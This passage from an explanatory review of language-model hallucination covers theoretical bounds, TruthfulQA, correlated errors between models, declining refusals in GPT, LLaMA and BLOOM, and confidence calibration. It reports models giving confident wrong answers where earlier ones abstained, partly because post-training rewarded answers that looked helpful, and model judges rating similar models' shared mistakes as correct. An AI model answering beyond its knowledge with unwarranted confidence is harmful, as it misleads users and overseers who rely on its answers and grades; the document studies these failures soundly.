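These arguments show that wrong answers exist, but not that they are common. The infinitely many questions a model fails on could all be ones that nobody asks. The singleton bound is more informative because it gives a rate. The stronger claim also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had already answered earlier versions of it by describing a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise abstains. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse a question about the halting problem, but they count the refusal as a different failure, incompleteness. If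 a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, a model can avoid hallucinating by leaving some questions unanswered, even though no model can answer every question correctly.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration would not let a model avoid false statements while still answering, if it cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability such a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. This holds whether the model spreads that probability widely or puts it all on one statement.

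In the version of Kalai and Vempala's bound with the weakest assumptions, a correction term grew with the amount of training data, so enough data might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove that term. More data can still reduce hallucination if it leads the model to make fewer new statements, because their result fixes the proportion of new statements that are false, not the number of new statements the model makes. They also suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination in models that keep making new statements.

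The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays, but Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it would make scientific discovery by a language model practically impossible. Known chemistry, for example, makes some untested compounds more plausible than others. The researchers therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one in four, a model that draws on the frontier produces one discovery for every three false statements.

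Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct proposals. A high singleton rate thus seems to make models more likely to go beyond their training data, which produces true statements as well as false ones.

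Many everyday facts are more predictable than birthdays but less predictable than chemistry. A model that has never seen the birthplace of the invented engineer Edda Quenby may still infer from her name and career that she was British. If that narrows the choice to ten equally likely cities, one guess in ten will be right. If the missing mass for such facts is 20%, guessing would produce errors on about 18% of questions instead of nearly 20%.

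## Errors that the training data repeat and that different models share

The singleton bound assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Real text contains many, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them too. If most pages about breaking a mirror mention seven years of bad luck, a model that has learned the text well will give that continuation a high probability. More text and more parameters may help a model learn where Edda Quenby was born, but they also help it learn a popular myth. Readers may have learned the same myth from similar pages, so the wrong answer may look right to them.

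### TruthfulQA and the largest models of 2021

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers with a high likelihood under the model's training data. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on topics such as health, law and conspiracy theories. For 437 of the questions, they tested candidates on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this filter.

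Models wrote their answers in full sentences, and the researchers judged them. An answer counted as true if it contained no false statements, so "I have no comment" was true but uninformative. The human baseline came from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Of that person's answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

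With the standard prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 did worse:

| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The larger versions gave at least as many useful true answers as the smallest. They were less truthful overall because they mostly gave false answers where the smallest gave empty or irrelevant ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

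The filter removed questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which lowered that model's score. But the smallest GPT-3 also outscored the largest on the unfiltered questions, and larger models also scored lower in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, so the wording of the questions does not explain the decline.

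### What happened to the trend

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report later multiple-choice results in which the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved with size again, though slowly. Anthropic had trained its models to answer as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Without this extra training, the models showed the earlier decline. This is fairly direct evidence that later training can reverse the trend, because leaked test questions in the pretraining text would have affected both versions.

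By 2025 the decline had apparently disappeared, even in large models without post-training. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. Evans and colleagues thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on it. They also report that larger pretrained models now tend to score higher than smaller ones, but well below chat models of similar general ability, and they attribute much of that gap to post-training. They were unsure whether the same holds when models write their own answers.

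*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared public scores for 63 pretrained models and found that the decline persists among small ones. In the Pythia family, which goes up to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a reasoning test rose, with a correlation of −0.989. Above a certain size, which ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, the two scores usually rose together. These turning points are rough because some families have only three or four models. Models trained on carefully selected text, such as Phi, showed no decline at any size. GPT-3's written answers were still getting worse at 175 billion parameters, so size alone cannot determine where the decline ends.

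Few comparable recent scores exist for written answers. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) rates 70% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 as true and 63% as informative. The prompt encouraged truthfulness and another language model judged the answers, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2021.

Multiple-choice scores may overstate the improvement. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules, such as picking the option least like the others, could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues doubt that models relied on such rules, because nearly all models did better on the new version, which has no odd one out. But *judging by the cover* describes a simple classifier that separates the new version's true answers from its false ones using only surface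 features, such as length and negation.

Leaked questions may have raised scores too, because the test and its answers have been public since 2021. Questions from other tests have leaked into training data. *Gaperon* (2025) identifies a website that posted many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers, and was part of the training text for OLMo-2. The size of any effect on TruthfulQA scores is unclear. Evans and colleagues add that developers may have used the test, or questions inspired by it, as a target for post-training.

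### Asking a second model

A user who doubts an answer might ask another model, but this reveals an error only if the second model answers differently. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, but if the second model is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 6%.

Agreement between two models misleads the user when both give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often this happens in 1,000 questions. If two models both answered a four-option question wrong and picked at random among the three wrong options, their answers would match a third of the time.

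| Second model wrong when the first is | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | one third | 810 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 60% | one third | 860 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 860 | 36 | 4.0% |
| 60% | always | 860 | 60 | 6.5% |

In the 60% case, fewer than 99% of agreed answers are right if the models give the same wrong answer to more than about 14% of the questions they both get wrong. With independent errors, that limit would be 82%. If 95% accuracy is enough, the limit in the 60% case is about 75%. Even in the last row, 93.5% of the agreed answers are right, compared with 90% of one model's answers.

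The last row applies to yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test of four models on 3,000 such questions about writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, with 71 models, pairs matched on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched on 42%, compared with 13% at random.

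More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. The regression results for HELM imply a match rate of about 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation below average accuracy, and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above it.

Fewer errors can still get past the check when the models are stronger, because stronger models make fewer errors overall. Suppose that the weaker models each get 30% of questions wrong and the stronger ones 10%, and that in both pairs the second model errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. The weaker pair would then agree on a wrong answer to 9.4% of questions (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.52) and the stronger pair to 4.4%, even though the check would miss 44% of the stronger model's errors and only 31% of the weaker model's.

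Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, right or wrong, when each samples from its own probabilities over the options. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies as these, but whose errors fall on random questions and spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

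For the invented models with four options, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or about 0.813. In the third row of the table, they agree on 896 of 1,000 questions, which gives a κ of 0.44.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both question sets, κ, which measures how alike two models' mistakes are, rose strongly with accuracy. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may make models' mistakes more alike.

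Later studies also find shared errors on other kinds of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but weaker models' votes also counted as much as the best model's.

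Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If the errors of *N* estimates have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, averaging 30 estimates is as accurate as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.91, which reduces the equivalent number to 1.1.

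### Models as judges of other models

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and shared errors distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, which marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own answer. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

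Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges that assessed written answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher grades even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

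### Shared training text or hard questions

Developers draw on much the same web pages, so their models could pick up the same falsehoods and lack the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that separately collected datasets covered and neglected much the same facts. But models can also err together without sharing any text, if some questions are harder for all of them. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each of two models independently gets 77% of the hard questions and 2.6% of the others wrong. Each model then errs on about 10% of all questions, and both err on about 6%.

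An especially tempting wrong option could lead models to the same mistake, whereas hard questions alone would not. The option may be tempting because the training text repeats it, or because the question makes a slip in reasoning easy. The models might also be right and the answer key wrong. In the study of small models' estimates, a check flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible errors in the key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not the main cause there.

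Question difficulty also seems to explain little of why more accurate models are more similar. In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues found that models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Models from one company probably share training text, but they may also share post-training methods.

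*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline that accounts for how often the other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. If two models give the same wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts, the appeal of those answers cannot be the whole explanation. However, the baseline also removes the effect of any misconception that all the models learned from the web, so it can reveal a common origin only where some models share more errors than others.

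Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Such groups would be expected if some models lacked knowledge that several questions required. Across 24 models, little of this grouping remained after accounting for the models' overall skill and their preference for certain answer letters. This is evidence against large knowledge gaps that only some models share, but the analysis could not distinguish a gap common to all 24 from the questions being hard.

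Comparing models with people could help separate the effect of shared training data from that of the questions, since people face the same questions with different sources of knowledge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so differences in the questions may account for part of the gap.

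The evidence that errors come from training text is strongest for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where the false beliefs were already circulating and small changes to the questions removed the problem. A more direct test for shared errors in general would be to train some pairs of models on the same text and others on separate collections, keep everything else the same, and compare the wrong answers within each pair. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues did this, because both groups studied existing models.

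## GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM compared: refusals, wrong answers and question difficulty

Shared errors would do less harm if models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) counted declined questions separately from wrong answers in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Newer and larger models answered more questions correctly, but they also declined less often and gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer declined.

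Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT family, from GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters, to two versions of GPT-4. Another ten are Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The remaining twelve are BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Seventeen of the 32 are "raw" models, which were only pretrained, and the other fifteen also had post-training.

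### Five tasks and three kinds of answer

| Task | Questions | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Obscurity of the city in the question |
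| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transforms | 730 | Reformat or edit supplied information | Length of the text and amount of editing |

The researchers surveyed mostly non-experts to convert each measure into a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how often participants expected an average person to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. A question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92, so the locality task probably contains few questions that most people would call easy.

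Each model received every question in 15 wordings, such as "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =". The researchers set the temperature to zero and used simple text-matching rules to classify about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an "I don't know" or text that did not answer the question.

### Better on hard questions, still wrong on easy ones

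Accuracy rose with size and post-training on all five tasks and fell as questions became harder for people. People's expectations are therefore somewhat useful for predicting where a model will fail. But almost no model had a range of easy questions on which it made no errors. None of the LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

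The 60% figure averages over all 15 wordings, so a model that could solve a problem in one wording but not another lost marks. This probably affected the raw LLaMA models most, because they were very sensitive to wording.

Zhou and colleagues use "difficulty concordance" to mean how closely a model's failures track the difficulty people have with the questions. A model with perfect concordance gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. For example, a model that could add only single digits would have perfect concordance, and its users would soon learn not to use it for longer numbers. A model that adds most 50-digit numbers correctly but sometimes fails on 3,913 plus 92 is far more accurate, but its errors are harder to predict. Post-trained models had lower difficulty concordance than raw ones.

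Errors on easy questions matter because people expect a model that answers hard questions correctly to get easy ones right too. This is reasonable with human experts, since someone who can do long additions in their head can usually do short ones. Suppose a user gives a model 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and checks only the hard answers, catching every error there. An old model gets 4 easy tasks and 10 hard ones wrong, so 4 errors go unnoticed. A new model gets 4 easy tasks and 2 hard ones wrong. Total errors fall from 14 to 6, but 4 still go unnoticed. If the user stops checking because the new model does well on hard tasks, all 6 go unnoticed, up from 4 with the old model.

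Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between what people find difficult and where models fail might shrink over time. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about the study, presents the results as evidence that the mismatch had not shrunk.

### From avoidance to wrong answers

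Avoidance fell sharply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

Much of the early avoidance came from raw models, which often produced text that nobody could read as an answer, rather than from caution. The smallest GPT-3 similarly gave empty or irrelevant replies in Lin and colleagues' test. Such output is useless but does not mislead anyone. Post-trained models more often avoided a question with a reply such as "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues consider this an improvement, though it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

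How often the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models declined to answer was at most weakly related to question difficulty, and it seldom rose faster than the error rate. A cautious model would decline more often as questions got harder, but most of these models still answered the hardest questions, where they were least accurate.

### Whether the models became less reliable

The paper's title could mean several things, because one model can have fewer errors than another and still look worse on a different measure. One of the paper's measures is the share of all non-correct responses that are wrong rather than avoidant:

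i / (a + i)

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *a* is the number of avoidant ones. Zhou and colleagues call a model with a high value "ultracrepidarian", a word for someone who gives opinions on matters beyond their knowledge. The table gives results for three invented models on the same 100 questions.

| Invented model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Wrong share of non-correct responses | Wrong share of answers given |
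|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 43% |
| E | 76 | 4 | 20 | 83% | 21% |
| F | 60 | 2 | 38 | 95% | 39% |

If model E replaces model D, wrong answers fall from 30 to 20, but their share of the non-correct responses rises from 50% to 83%. An answer from E is about half as likely to be wrong as one from D, though a reader who saw only that share might conclude that E was worse. If model F replaces D, both the share and the number of wrong answers rise. The three classes add up to 100, so wrong answers increase whenever avoidance falls by more than accuracy rises. From D to F, avoidance falls by 28 points and accuracy rises by 20, so wrong answers rise by 8.

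Post-trained models in the study resembled F more than E. They gave more correct answers than raw models but also more wrong ones, so the title is based on more than the ratio. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, described the change as "more correct, but also more incorrect", according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

This still does not show whether users were worse off. A user who needs an answer may prefer F to D, because F gives 20 more correct answers and each of its answers is slightly less likely to be wrong. But a user who would act on an unnoticed error, such as a wrong drug dose, might prefer D. The title is accurate if reliability means giving few wrong answers and failing where people expect it. If reliability means the share of questions answered correctly, these models became more reliable.

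### Size and post-training

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 ada in both size and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which difference reduced avoidance. The LLaMA and BLOOM families allow a better comparison because they contain nine pairs, three from LLaMA 2 and six from BLOOM, each made up of a raw pretrained model and its post-trained version. Post-training added at most 2.4% to the amount of text a BLOOM model was trained on.

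Zhou and colleagues plotted these models, along with the other raw models, against the computation used in training. Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Because the raw and post-trained models in each pair share the same pretraining, this is good evidence that post-training itself reduced avoidance. The comparison is less controlled for the BLOOM pairs, because the researchers rounded the weights of at least the largest post-trained model to 4 bits to fit it on their hardware.

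Among raw models, correct answers increased with computation, but wrong answers also increased considerably. Among post-trained models, wrong answers did not decrease with computation. The share of non-correct responses that were wrong also grew with scale. The models come from three families that differ in training text and release date, so computation may not be the only cause of this trend.

Small and large models were trained on the same amount of text within GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, and on nearly the same amount within BLOOM. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of model size and post-training, but provide little evidence about whether more text alone would have had the same effect.

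Zhou and colleagues do not think the fall in avoidance was inevitable. Developers wanted high benchmark scores and answers that looked helpful, and post-training usually penalised hedging. Some later models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 in Topaz and colleagues' test, decline to answer far more often.

### Sensitivity to wording

A user can't easily tell what a model can do if a small change of wording changes the result. Zhou and colleagues measured this sensitivity to wording by taking a random correct answer, asking the same question in a randomly chosen wording, and finding the probability that the new answer was also correct. They did the same for answers that were not correct, averaged the two probabilities, and rescaled the average so that 0 means wording decides everything and 100 means it makes no difference.

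Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 12 of 15 wordings and another in only 3 of 15. Then 80% of its correct answers are to a question it gets right 80% of the time, and 20% are to a question it gets right 20% of the time. The chance that a correct answer stays correct when the question is reworded is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. By symmetry, an answer that is not correct also stays that way 68% of the time. Rescaling 68% from a range of 50–100% to 0–100 gives a stability of 36.

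Post-trained models were more stable across prompt wordings than raw ones, and the difference was larger in the GPT family than in LLaMA. GPT-3 davinci and the raw LLaMA models could solve some easy problems only with certain wordings. Even the post-trained models were still sensitive to wording at some levels of difficulty. Some wordings produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a hard problem might get worse results on easy ones.

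Newer models still have this weakness to varying degrees. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure based on ten variants of each request. On requests that specified a number of words, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter measure, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%.

### Which wrong answers people accepted

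In a second survey, participants marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues focused on how often participants marked wrong answers as correct. They found that this was rare enough for people to rely on their own checking only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Both are easy to verify. Anyone can compare the letters of a proposed word with those of the anagram, even if they could not have found the word themselves. Answers to the locality task are harder to verify, because a wrong city looks as plausible as the right one to someone without a map. Participants often recognised that a question was hard but still accepted a wrong answer, although they could have chosen "unsure".

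Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range may include correct answers that participants rejected, so it is not necessarily the share of errors they missed. Most participants were non-experts, and they were paid £9 an hour. A chemist would presumably catch more errors in graduate-level chemistry.

The paper plots these mistakes against question difficulty, not model size. It shows that people accept many wrong answers, including on questions they know to be hard, but it doesn't show that larger models' wrong answers are more convincing. The undetected error rate could still have risen with model size because there were more wrong answers to miss. A later section covers other studies of readers that test this more directly.

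### Objections, and tests of later models

The researchers submitted the paper in June 2023. By the time it appeared in September 2024, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll says he tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on those GPT-4 had failed. In the same collection of reactions, the data scientist Andreas Kaltenbrunner objects that anagrams, additions and geographical puzzles are especially hard for language models and that few people use the models for them.

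Kaltenbrunner's point matters most for anagrams. Because a token often contains several letters, a model may have trouble with a rearrangement that a child can see. It is unsurprising that models and people find different anagrams difficult, and this mismatch may not extend to ordinary requests. But the science and transforms tasks are closer to everyday use, and most models made errors on easy questions there too.

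In an informal follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On very hard tasks, the two o1 models often worked for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate failures, the examples show that the problems still occurred but not how often. Similarly, Haya Coll's manual test can show that models sometimes avoided these problems, but not how often.

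Later studies on other tasks also found errors on simple questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that leading models could solve graduate-level problems but failed at some elementary ones, and that larger models did not seem to close the gap. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the details of school maths problems and found that capable models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically on some versions. An average score can hide failures concentrated in certain kinds of question. A model that scores 99.9% makes 1,000 errors in a million questions, and a user whose work involves one of the failing versions may see many of them.

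*EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, has results for eleven models, some as recent as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All of them scored lower on advanced problems than on easy ones, by 0.006 to 0.181 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap was statistically significant for only one model on the researchers' preferred test. Here too, errors do not seem to follow difficulty closely, although with only 34 types of advanced problem, the test could have missed moderate differences. The number of steps in the solution predicted errors better, with each extra step raising the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth.

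None of these studies repeats Zhou and colleagues' full comparison on current models, using the same tasks, human difficulty ratings and three classes of answer. There is good evidence that models released after GPT-4 still make unexpected errors on easy questions, but much less evidence about whether larger models still give wrong answers where smaller ones would avoid answering.

To decline the right questions, a model needs some indication of which ones it will get wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the model had rated as easy.

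Moros-Daval (2025), who also worked on the 2024 study, proposes instead in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* that a model reply "I don't know" whenever its measured confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%. The aim is a "safe operating area" in which the model answers easy questions correctly or declines them.

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 easy questions right. If 4 of its 5 wrong answers and 6 of its right ones fall below the confidence threshold, the user receives 89 correct answers, 10 abstentions and 1 error. But if all 5 wrong answers are above it, the threshold withholds 6 correct answers and no errors.

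## Whether a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to fall below it. Small language models usually state a confidence of 80% to 100% whether they are right or wrong, so their stated confidence does little to identify errors. Many larger models do better, but part of the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes. Models also give some wrong answers with high certainty, even to questions they can answer correctly.

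### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. Suppose a user asks where the invented engineer Edda Quenby was born, and the model begins its answer with "Leeds", which it gave a probability of 40%. This number depends on wording as well as on the fact, because the model divides probability between "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds", even though they make the same claim. Many companies also don't let users see their models' token probabilities.

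Another approach is to ask the same question several times, at a temperature above zero, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, ignores differences in wording by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, approximate it as

SE = −(1/C) Σ log p(c_i)

where *C* is the number of groups and p(c_i) is the probability of the *i*th group. If five answers all mean Leeds, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. If four mean Leeds and one means York, it is 0.92 (using natural logarithms), and five different cities give 1.61. Low entropy therefore indicates high certainty. But a model that gives the same wrong city five times also gets an entropy of 0.

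A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high". This works with any chatbot and takes only one reply. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

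ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here *N* is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin *b*, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, c_i, and the outcome, y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, which an earlier section used for detectors, measures discrimination. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

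AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table applies the three measures to invented models.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | always 90% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| H | 85% | always 90% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| J | 50% | 90% for right answers, 80% for wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1 |

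Replacing model G with model H reduces the calibration error from 40 points to 5. The user is better off because wrong answers fall from 50 to 15 per 100. But model H still states 90% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, so the user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Model J has the worst calibration of the three, but it gives all its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

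The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and has accuracy *a*, it equals

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The second term remains even when calibration is perfect, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

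### Stated confidence in eleven small models

Small models in practice behave much like G and H. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each reply had to contain an option letter and a whole-number confidence.

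Shen first had to fix the TruthfulQA questions. The correct option was A in all 817, so a model that always chose A would have got a perfect score. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. It was no lower for the smallest models, some of which were no more accurate than random guessing. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family.

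| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

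Calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose towards the models' stated confidence, which was already high. An exception is the step from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on ARC, where accuracy rose but calibration error also rose slightly. Judging from the figures, average stated confidence rose from about 88% to about 98% in that step.

Discrimination also improved, but much less. Even the 14-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of only 0.655 on ARC. Gemma 3 12B had a lower AUROC, 0.509, even though it answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly.

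Token probabilities may be more informative than stated confidence. Plaut and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.712 for Llama 3 8B using the probability of its chosen answer. Shen found 0.538 and 0.519 for Llama 3.1 8B using stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and slightly different models.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer can correct stated confidence afterwards, using questions with known answers. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant *T*:

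ĉ = σ(log(c/(1 − c))/T)

Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive number *T* keeps them positive. When σ turns them back into a probability, the corrected confidence is therefore still above 50%, however large *T* is. The smallest Qwen model got only 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so Shen could prove that a calibration error of at least 27.6 points would remain. The measured error was 28.3 points. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, reduced it to 6.0 points.

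Neither method helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. Both preserve the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same.

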